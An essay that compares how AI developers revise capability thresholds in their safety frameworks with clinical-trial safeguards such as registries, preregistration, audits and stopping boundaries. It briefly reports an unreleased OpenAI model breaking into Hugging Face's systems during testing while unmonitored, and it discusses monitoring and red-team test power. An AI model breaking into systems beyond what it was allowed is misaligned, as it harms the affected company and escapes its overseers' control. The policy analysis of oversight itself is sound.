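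An example in the policy shows how demanding that is. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled only if that gain comes in a single year. Now suppose AI tools double researchers' productivity, and the researchers achieve two years of efficiency gains (ninefold) in one year. Computing power still grows threefold, so the total gain is 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress. The model would cross a threshold based on productivity but not the one Anthropic chose.

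Anthropic therefore took the reading that would trigger its plans later. It said on its policy page that the edit did not significantly change the substance. It was franker in the changelog inside the policy, where it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

Version 3.4, from July 8, 2026, narrowed the threshold again. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help. The second requirement rules out a case in which a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools restored it to its old level. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of better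 ones, and that this has been hard to define.

That aim is coherent, and steady progress is less alarming than runaway progress, but the timing is uncomfortable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of July 15, one week after the new definition took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the unredacted report that AI progress at the company had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

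A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", so Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it. The two remaining promises to delay also depend on this label.

### The chemical and biological threshold

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, from May 26, 2026, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. With it, the team could do the whole job itself, from designing the agent to spreading it.

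The threshold that Anthropic added in version 2.1, in 2025, covered models that could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state. The 2026 wording is broader because the team no longer has to belong to a state, but also narrower because the model has to replace the specialist from start to finish. A model that made a state's existing specialists five times as productive would plausibly have met the 2025 threshold but might not meet the 2026 one.

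Anthropic publicly explained the revision only by saying that it would "better track the threat model of concern". It launched a new model, Claude Fable 5, two weeks later. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the new AI research threshold acceptable, though harder to understand, but worried that the new biological threshold ignored other routes to a weapon.

His broader complaint is that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will probably change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He doesn't want to ban companies from loosening their rules, because they would then never write strict ones. But he thinks they should need a much stronger reason to loosen a rule when a decision about a particular model is pending, and that they should sometimes follow a rule they now consider foolish, despite the drawbacks. He also expects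 developers to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it falls outside the written threshold. He credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with good recent decisions about what to release.

### November 2026, when Anthropic declared the threshold met

The AI research threshold was an early test of his prediction. Zinner traces how Anthropic described it in successive versions of the prospectus for its share offering. On October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a major acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

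The day before, Anthropic had said in a document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on an acceleration it expects as well as one it observes.

Anthropic narrowed the threshold's definition in July and still declared four months later that it had met the threshold. This counts against the suspicion that it would keep moving the threshold to avoid reaching it, although the declaration appeared in a prospectus, where leaving out bad news is legally risky. Outsiders cannot check the forecast behind the decision because Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

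Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stop, but its policy calls for plans such as ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats. The company said it was still evaluating the implications. In the same month, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) for laws limiting the speed of AI self-improvement and wrote that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps in that direction. He still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

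### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it on April 15, 2025. No OpenAI model had yet reached the High level in cybersecurity, so the company had less at stake than in the later cases. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer procedures.

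OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework cut four risk levels to two by removing Low and Medium. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic conceded that the lower levels had little practical effect, since every new model would be at least Medium and everyone agreed that Medium models could be released. He still thought they had helped people think about how far a model was from danger. A second critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

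OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause on lowering safeguards after a rival's release, which resembles a planned adaptation in a trial because OpenAI set the conditions in advance. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. When it declared in September that its model Astra had reached Critical, it based the case for release on its own safeguards and did not cite any rival.

OpenAI announced the second rewrite on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and gave a reason besides Astra's possible Critical ability. During a test in July, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.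 The company concluded that it needed safeguards throughout training as well as before release, and said the new framework would bring them together.

Its conduct in those weeks suggests tightening, though it doesn't show where the rewritten thresholds will be. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It also required monitoring that added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

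OpenAI did not change the threshold itself before applying it to Astra. The company's September 1 announcement gives the same two conditions for Critical as the April 2025 framework. These conditions also define the top cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with California and EU rules and that was already public in May 2026. If OpenAI loosened one document and not the other, the mismatch would be easy to see.

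OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December 2026. On September 28, it was still "working on a framework" for structured safety arguments during training, according to its post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, describes safeguards at each stage from research to release.

OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, so it had to decide what they should be while also deciding whether Astra's were good enough. This is like registering a trial's outcome on time but choosing the cut-off for success after collecting the patients' readings. OpenAI published test results with its decision. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI had not said beforehand what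 rate would be enough.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has mostly announced additions since. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each capability threshold and set out a process for choosing safeguards before release. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and said more about models that might resist human control. In April 2026 it introduced a new kind of capability level. These announcements describe a framework that has tightened in scope by covering more risks. However,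 they are the company's own summaries, and a reader would have to compare the full texts to find any wording that was weakened.

### What the version histories leave out

The biggest gap in the public record is what staff knew when they drafted a change. Anthropic's changelog says that the July 2026 revision of the AI research threshold followed "further issues that have come up in discussion", above all the question of how to treat progress that was steady only because of AI. Someone may have raised this question as a hypothetical, or staff may have seen internal figures that made it a practical one.

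The people who draft these changes are not blinded either. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose revisions and also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board approves revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The policy does not require anyone involved to be unaware of test results.

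Making a change shortly before a launch is weaker evidence than it seems that the launch prompted the change. The changes to the security standard and the biological threshold both took effect within two weeks before a launch, but if a company launches a model every two months, about 23% of randomly timed changes would also fall within two weeks before a launch.

Outside evaluators can see more, but they can't always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was also assessing the pace of research, not why Anthropic had changed its definition. No version history records a developer's decision to make a test easier without changing the written threshold.

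### The revisions side by side

| Revision | What the company knew or had said | Direction | Main reason given | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A year of tests and four admitted shortfalls | Mostly looser, with one new threshold | Fixed tests and methods go out of date | Detailed changelog, no redline listed |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Little on the record | Mostly tighter | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Changelog, no redline listed |
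| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | First ASL-3 model eight days from release | Looser security standard | Insiders add little to the risks at this level | Changelog and redline |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | AI research threshold becoming hard to rule out | Looser promise to pause, more reporting | A pause by one company could make the world less safe | Separate post, no redline listed |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | As for 3.0 | Looser than one reading of the old text | Ambiguous wording | Changelog and redline |
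| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | No threshold affected | Tighter oversight | None stated | Changelog and redline |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | New model two weeks from launch | Narrower biological threshold, according to a critic | Better match to the threat | Changelog and redline |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Research pace close to the threshold a week later, by METR's calculation | Looser threshold, mixed changes to reporting | The threshold should capture runaway progress | Changelog with reasons |
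| OpenAI, April 2025 | No model yet at High in cybersecurity | Mixed | Sharper focus, clearer procedures | Announcement |
| OpenAI, rewrite announced August 2026 | Astra possibly at Critical; another model had broken into Hugging Face | Not yet known; old threshold applied to Astra | Safeguards must also cover training | Announcement of the plan |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 to April 2026 | Not examined | Mostly tighter in scope | Coverage of more risks | Announcements |

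## Which of medicine's tools transfer to AI thresholds

Outsiders can learn more from Anthropic's changelogs than readers could from most of the trial papers COMPare audited, and no law required the company to write its early changelogs. But Anthropic keeps the record itself, decides which changes need explaining, and approves its own revisions. In medicine, outsiders do at least part of each of those jobs.

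### A registry for frameworks

The nearest AI counterpart to a registry entry is a safety framework on the developer's own website. Anthropic has promised to log every future change to its policy both on its website and in the document itself. A template framework from METR (2025) includes a changelog section that other developers can copy.

No independent party holds these records. A trial sponsor can edit its entry on ClinicalTrials.gov but cannot remove the earlier versions, whereas an AI developer can replace an old file on its own website, and outsiders would notice only if somebody had saved a copy.

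Two governments are close to having a registry. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office, which oversees these models for the EU, unredacted access to their framework and each update within five business days of confirming it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) will give New York a state office that can demand copies of frameworks.

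Neither government has to publish what it collects. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories publish summaries of their frameworks only when needed to reduce risks. An EU official could therefore spot an unannounced edit that a journalist would miss. Medical journals refused to count entries hidden from the public as registration, and the same rule would place little burden on AI developers because the main ones already publish their frameworks.

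Unlike trial registries, the Code also requires signatories to estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to state the assumptions behind the estimate. The version histories in the previous section rarely show what staff expected when they changed a threshold. If a developer forecast in March that it would reach a tier in June, and raised the threshold for that tier in May, the AI Office would have a record of both the forecast and the change.

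As in medicine, a registry would probably help more with later checks than with changing behaviour by itself. It would at least be cheap, because there are few frameworks to register. METR counted only twelve, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov has more than half a million entries.

### Registering the tests

Even with a registry of frameworks, a developer could keep a threshold's wording and choose an easier test. Preregistration, which means filing a study's plan before collecting the data, would make that harder. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

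Gringras's study shows that it can be done. Gringras tested six models on four sets of safety questions and scored 60,112 answers, following a plan lodged with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for researchers. Gringras then realised that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not measure it, so added a proper test in an addendum to the plan and kept the old questions as a comparison. A good trial amendment likewise records the old measure, the new one and the reason for the change.

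The results also show how specific a plan must be. Making the same questions open-ended instead of multiple choice changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Detecting refusals with a keyword search instead of an AI judge would have changed four of five exploratory findings. A developer that registered only "a sycophancy test" could still do a lot to influence its result by choosing the question format and scoring method.

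Vaccaro offers a template that closes many of these gaps. Researchers use it to record the exact model version, the full prompts, the scoring method and how they treat refusals, and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the test. That disclosure matters because a time stamp is weaker evidence in AI than in medicine. A sponsor could hardly run a 600-patient trial in secret and register it afterwards, but a developer can run many automated tests in an afternoon, look at the scores and then register its plan. A plan registered before the model finishes training would be more convincing, because nobody could yet have the finished model's scores.

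The AI tests that most resemble clinical trials are uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the performance of people who have the model by that of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Suppose ten novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using web search, and another ten attempt it using the model. One succeeds in the first group and five in the second. The ratio is 5, but with so few people the p-value is about 0.14, so the developer could truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

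Developers usually want an uplift study to find no uplift, so its registered plan has to guard against tests that are too weak to detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, for instance a ratio of 5. They warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks. They also want a developer that claims safety to show that the effect lies within limits it set beforehand.

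Red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, can be too weak in the same way. A model that produces harmful output once in every 1,000 attempts would get through 520 prompts without a failure about 59% of the time. Kaur shows how to calculate, before running a test, what a clean result would prove. Testers need 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a model that fails once in 100 attempts, and about 3,000 for one that fails once in 1,000. If the registered plan included this calculation, the developer could not easily claim more than its test could show.

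Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to run a secure registry for uplift studies. Independent experts would review each plan before the study began. Because the plans may contain dangerous details, only authorised people could read them. The developer could still publish the cut-off, the number of participants and the date.

The review would probably do more good than the time stamp. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies in the behavioural sciences tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. That is reassuring when researchers are tempted to exaggerate an effect, but much less so when the company wants a null result, because registering a weak test early does not make it stronger.

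### Declaring changes with reasons

California law now requires the largest AI developers to declare and explain changes, a duty like CONSORT's. New York law will soon do the same, and the EU's Code contains a stricter version. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law covering safety frameworks and transparency.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
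|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | The same | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, if they sign |
| Which changes count | Material modifications | Material modifications | Any update |
| Duty | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | The same | Write a changelog saying how and why, with a version number and date; give the AI Office the full text within five business days |
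| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, review them at least once a year, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. This makes a voluntary framework binding, much as a protocol binds a sponsor. But the developer can still rewrite the framework at any time, so a company that expects to breach it can loosen it first, publish a reason and stay within the law.

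SB 53 does not define a material modification of a framework. It also does not require the company to mark what changed, keep the old version online, or disclose which test results its staff had seen before the change. The company can redact trade secrets and security details from the published text, but it must describe what it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53's 30-day limit can also matter, because it would have let Anthropic wait until August 7 to publish its July 8 revision of the AI research threshold, more than three weeks after the cutoff date for its assessment of its models. The EU's Code would have required Anthropic to give the AI Office the new text by July 15 if it confirmed the revision on the day it took effect.

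New York's law closely follows California's, but it requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds and other matters, while California's requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so a possible lawsuit and bad publicity probably deter developers more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter to any developer. The European Commission can also demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

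California's attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 15 he sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). As the state summarises it, the case is about OpenAI's conduct during development, so it may not clarify what counts as a proper justification for changing a framework.

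The break-in also exposed a gap in the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the break-in triggered none of the state's disclosure rules, and that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The governor's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on September 30 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California would need to ensure fuller reporting of serious incidents, and they treated how detailed frameworks must be as a choice the state had yet to make. That choice affects thresholds because a company can reinterpret a vague framework without modifying it.

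CONSORT's record suggests that a duty to declare changes achieves little without enforcement. These laws have named enforcers and few companies to watch, so most developers will probably publish their revisions, which should make silent changes rarer. The laws will do less to prevent changes that a company discloses and justifies but makes because of an unwelcome test result.

### Outside audits

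The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, does work much like COMPare's. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

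OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had both High cyber ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it explained the ambiguous rule in the same document that applied it to a new model, like a researcher who explains in the final paper what the protocol meant by "CD4 count". If the explanation is an interpretation, SB 53 requires no notice of a modification. If it narrows the rule, OpenAI should have published a new framework and a justification.

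An auditor working from public documents can find this kind of dispute but can seldom settle it, because the answer depends on the company's internal drafts and meetings. Two developers have recently let outsiders in. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, all organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

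| Auditor | What it can see | Who sets the scope | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPare | Protocols, registries and papers open to the public | The auditors | Nobody; journals could refuse letters, but the team posted its coding online |
| Midas Project | Public frameworks and safety reports | The auditors | Nobody |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal information | Depends on the access Anthropic grants | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
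| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Internal information | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

COMPare checked every trial in five journals over six weeks, so no journal could steer it away from an embarrassing paper. The embedded evaluators depend on continued permission, and redactions can remove the evidence readers need, as happened with METR's November assessment of Anthropic. But they can see things that COMPare never could, and with access to drafts and internal test results, they could establish when a revision began and which scores the people revising it had read. They could publish those dates without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

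Anthropic has taken a small step towards outside control of such reviews. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. A short amendment would be enough to extend that power to loosened thresholds.

Employees are another source of inside information. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a violation of the law to the attorney general. Because the law requires a company to follow its framework, such an employee could report a skipped test that the framework had promised and be legally protected. If the company had published a self-serving revision in the proper form, there might be no violation to report, and the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the revision created a specific and substantial danger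 to be protected.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act, as enacted, requires an outside audit of compliance with a framework. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, according to the California Assembly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped a requirement for third-party auditors.

COMPare's experience suggests that audits would find problems but not necessarily get them fixed. AI auditors have two advantages over COMPare. They can complain to an attorney general who has the power to sue, and there are few enough revisions for them to check every one.

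### Approval before a change takes effect

Unlike the sponsor of a drug trial, Anthropic does not need an outside body's consent to make an important change. Its trust can advise the board on revisions but cannot veto them. The board can stop a careless change, but it also has a duty to the company.

Nothing in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code gives a government the power to refuse a revision. California and New York require developers to publish revisions after making them, and the EU's AI Office receives an update only once the developer has confirmed it. New York comes closest to requiring a licence, because from 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not thresholds. The European Commission can act against a dangerous model, which is more like FDA's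 power to halt a trial than a power to approve amendments.

Approval would need a test for deciding which changes matter, since nobody wants a regulator to review corrected spelling. An AI version of the EU's "substantial modification" test for trials could ask two questions:

- Could a model with the same abilities now trigger fewer or weaker requirements?
- Does the change make it harder to tell whether a model has reached a threshold?

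If the answer to either question is yes, the change is substantial and the developer must wait for approval. Otherwise, the developer only has to give notice.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, excluded more kinds of insider from the threats the ASL-3 Security Standard covers. A model at the same threshold then needed less protection against theft, so the change was substantial. Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over external reviews and required the company to brief the trust regularly. This version weakened no requirement and made no threshold harder to assess, so notice would be enough.

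Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision", and a company that classified its own changes might have sent both versions through the easier process. The UK addresses this problem by letting the regulator reject the class a sponsor proposes. Many revisions also mix important and trivial changes. Version 3.1 settled the meaning of the AI research threshold, which would need approval, but it also made a change that wouldn't, stating more clearly that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it wanted.

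If Anthropic had applied for approval on May 14, 2025, the day version 2.2 took effect, and a regulator had taken the 49 days that the EU allows for trials, the answer would have come on July 2. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or postpone its May 22 launch by almost six weeks, even if it was right that the extra insiders added little risk.

A waiting period would be a milder remedy. The EU's Code already requires a developer to finalize its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but it sets no such interval for updates. Applying the same two-week wait when a developer loosens its framework would give regulators and critics time to object. It would have delayed version 2.2 or the launch by six days.

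Medicine has little direct evidence on whether requiring approval for changes prevents bad ones. The Danish trials that Chan and colleagues studied needed an ethics committee's approval, but many of the researchers reported a different primary outcome instead of seeking an amendment. A developer could likewise leave its threshold unchanged but interpret it leniently, so a regulator would have to check decisions about models as well as edits to the framework.

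### Revising a threshold blind

People who have not seen a model's scores cannot adjust a threshold to suit those scores. A developer could therefore have a small panel, preferably including outsiders, decide on proposed revisions after seeing the threat analysis and older models' scores, but not the newest model's. The panel's decision would deserve the kind of trust that the ACTT-1 statisticians earned by changing their trial's outcome measure while blinded.

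Keeping the panel blind would be difficult. Scores often rise fairly steadily from one model to the next, so panel members could roughly guess the newest model's scores. Staff who use the model at work would know even more, much as a doctor can tell from side effects who is taking the drug. A request shortly before a launch to revise the cybersecurity threshold would also be a strong hint about how the model had scored.

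Blinding also removes useful knowledge. The people who tested the newest model may be the first to see that a threshold is badly worded, and a panel that cannot hear their evidence might keep a bad threshold or replace it with a worse one. Anthropic would have to separate proposing revisions from judging risk assessments, since the same two executives now do both.

Delaying when the new rule takes effect would achieve much of the same purpose without hiding anything. The developer could loosen a threshold at any time, but only for models whose training had not yet begun. Staff could freely study the current model, because nothing they changed could help it pass. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have judged its July 2026 models by the definition of the AI research threshold it used before July 8. It could also have published the result under the new definition, as the PACE investigators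 could have done with their two definitions of recovery. The drawback is that the company would sometimes have to apply a rule it believed was wrong to one more generation of models.

Blinding transfers much more easily to the scoring of tests. Gringras used a blinded assessor, and a developer can, with very little effort, hide from its graders which model produced an answer. This keeps the graders' hopes from influencing the scores, but it doesn't restrict who moves the threshold.

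### Ranking the tools

The order below is a judgement, because nobody has tested these tools on AI developers and the medical evidence covers only some of them.

| Tool | Ease of transfer (1 = easiest) | Likely effect (1 = largest) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring changes with reasons | 1 | 5 | A duty to mark changes and disclose which results staff had seen |
| Registry of frameworks | 2 | 4 | A public archive that developers do not control |
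| Outside audits | 3 | 2 | A right of access and an authority that must respond |
| Preregistered tests | 4 | 3 | A secure registry with independent review |
| Approval of loosenings | 5 | 1 | A body with the legal power and expertise to refuse |
| Blinded revision | 6 | 6 | A way to stop knowledge of the newest model from leaking |

Approval ranks first for effectiveness because it is the only one of these tools that could stop an openly declared change made for a bad reason. This ranking assumes a competent and independent regulator. With a weak regulator, approval could be worse than nothing, because a developer could cite it in its own defence.

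Audits rank above preregistration because an embedded evaluator can examine both the threshold and the test, including tests the company ran but never reported. The gap is small, and the order would reverse if companies restricted access or redacted heavily. Delaying when looser thresholds take effect would rank well above blinding on both scales, since a company could adopt the delay by adding a single sentence to its framework.

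## Where the analogy fails

A trial's outcome supports a claim about a treatment, whereas a capability threshold triggers an action. A doctor who learns that a sponsor switched outcomes can give the paper less weight, but nobody can correct in a similar way for a safeguard that a developer never put in place. Sticking to a bad initial choice is also more harmful with a threshold, because a threshold set too high leaves people unprotected, while a poorly chosen outcome mostly wastes a trial.

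The action a threshold triggers can also bias the judgment of whether a model has reached it. GovAI points out that under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold could mean very costly protections or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Anthropic used this as an argument for weaker promises.

The best reply is that many trials also have a trigger, called a stopping boundary. Researchers set it in advance and should halt the trial if the results reach it, because the treatment is then clearly harming people, clearly helping them or very unlikely to prove better. A stopping boundary resembles a capability threshold more closely than an outcome does.

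### How a stopping boundary works

*Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* describes a trial of whether treating symptomless yeast infections in pregnancy prevents premature birth. The researchers planned one interim analysis, when they knew the outcomes for half the women. The p-value had to be 0.0031 or less at that analysis, or 0.0497 or less at the end. Together, these thresholds kept the total chance of a false positive at 5%.

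Suppose each group has 250 women at the halfway look, and 30 untreated and 15 treated women have given birth early. The p-value is about 0.02, which would be significant in an ordinary test but does not reach the boundary, so the trial continues. If only 9 treated women had given birth early, the p-value would be below 0.001, and the monitoring committee would tell the trial's steering group that the treatment clearly works.

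The boundary for stopping early is strict because each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. According to *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, researchers who apply the usual 5% test at every look and stop at the first significant result get false positives more than 8% of the time with two looks and more than 11% with four. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, the kind used in the premature-birth trial, are very strict early on and relax later. In the paper, they kept the false-positive rate close to 5%, and adding one early look raised the maximum group size only from 500 people to 502.

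Stopping boundaries leave room for judgement, as AI companies' thresholds do. In the premature-birth trial, the committee advises and the steering group decides, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises its leadership. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says a protocol should state who will see the interim results and who makes the final decision to stop. It gives the example of a trial whose researchers may continue past a boundary if they have other reasons to.

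The comparison also rightly focuses the argument on where to draw the line. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as if it had used different stopping boundaries. The measure was a hazard ratio, which is below 1 if the new treatment delays death or worsening of the disease. With an O'Brien–Fleming design, the ratio at the second look was 0.87, just below the 0.88 limit for abandoning the trial, so the trial would have continued. A Pocock design, which is less strict at early looks, set the limit at 0.85. The ratio at its second look, which came somewhat later, was 0.88, so the trial would have stopped. Either design is acceptable if the researchers choose it beforehand. If they chose after the second look, they could get whichever decision they preferred, and a developer that moves a threshold after testing a model has the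 same freedom.

Boundaries can also be flexible without losing their value. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, researchers can change the number and timing of looks at the data during a trial, as long as they have already fixed the spending function. This formula sets how much of the permitted 5% chance of a false positive they may use up by each stage. A developer could similarly stay free to replace its tests but fix in advance how far all its revisions together may loosen a threshold.

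### Where the stopping boundary breaks down

Statisticians can calculate how often a stopping boundary will halt a trial of a useless drug, but no one can do the same for a threshold such as "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise". Even a numerical test gives only weak evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts with one that does so once in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful output favours the safer model by a factor of only about 1.3. If the more dangerous model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 attempts and the safer one fails half as often, even 100,000 clean prompts favour the safer model by a factor of less than two.

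Kaur also shows a way around this. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts do in the first comparison. But testers would need to know both rates, and they can hardly measure the first without a model they already know to be dangerous.

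Tests with human attackers could produce error rates like those from a clinical trial, but they would be expensive. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, considers groups that each have about $1 million to spend on getting a dangerous capability out of a model. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such groups would succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts, all of which would have to fail. The physician estimates that this would cost about $3 billion, roughly 100 times as much as a comparable drug trial. Tests with automated attackers would be far cheaper, but they would not directly measure what people can do.

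The same physician notes that drug trials are designed to test whether a drug harms the people who take it, not whether someone could use it as a weapon. Attackers also study a model's safeguards to get around them, which patients don't do with a trial's stopping boundary. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

### Trials end, but thresholds carry over

Each clinical trial starts without data, so the sponsor can choose its outcome measure before anyone has seen results. A capability threshold applies to successive models, so the people who revise it have always seen recent scores. If applied strictly, the medical rule against changing a measure after seeing results would forbid every revision.

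Platform trials weaken this objection. They can run for years under a single master protocol, adding new treatments and dropping those that fail. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* simulated a related design, in which several treatments pass through stages with a p-value threshold at each. One version set the threshold at 0.0005 for the first two stages and 0.025 for the last. The organisers of a platform trial know how earlier treatments did when they set the thresholds for the next one, which is acceptable because the next treatment has not yet produced any results. The delay proposed in the previous section, under which a looser threshold applies only to future models, would put a developer in a similar position.

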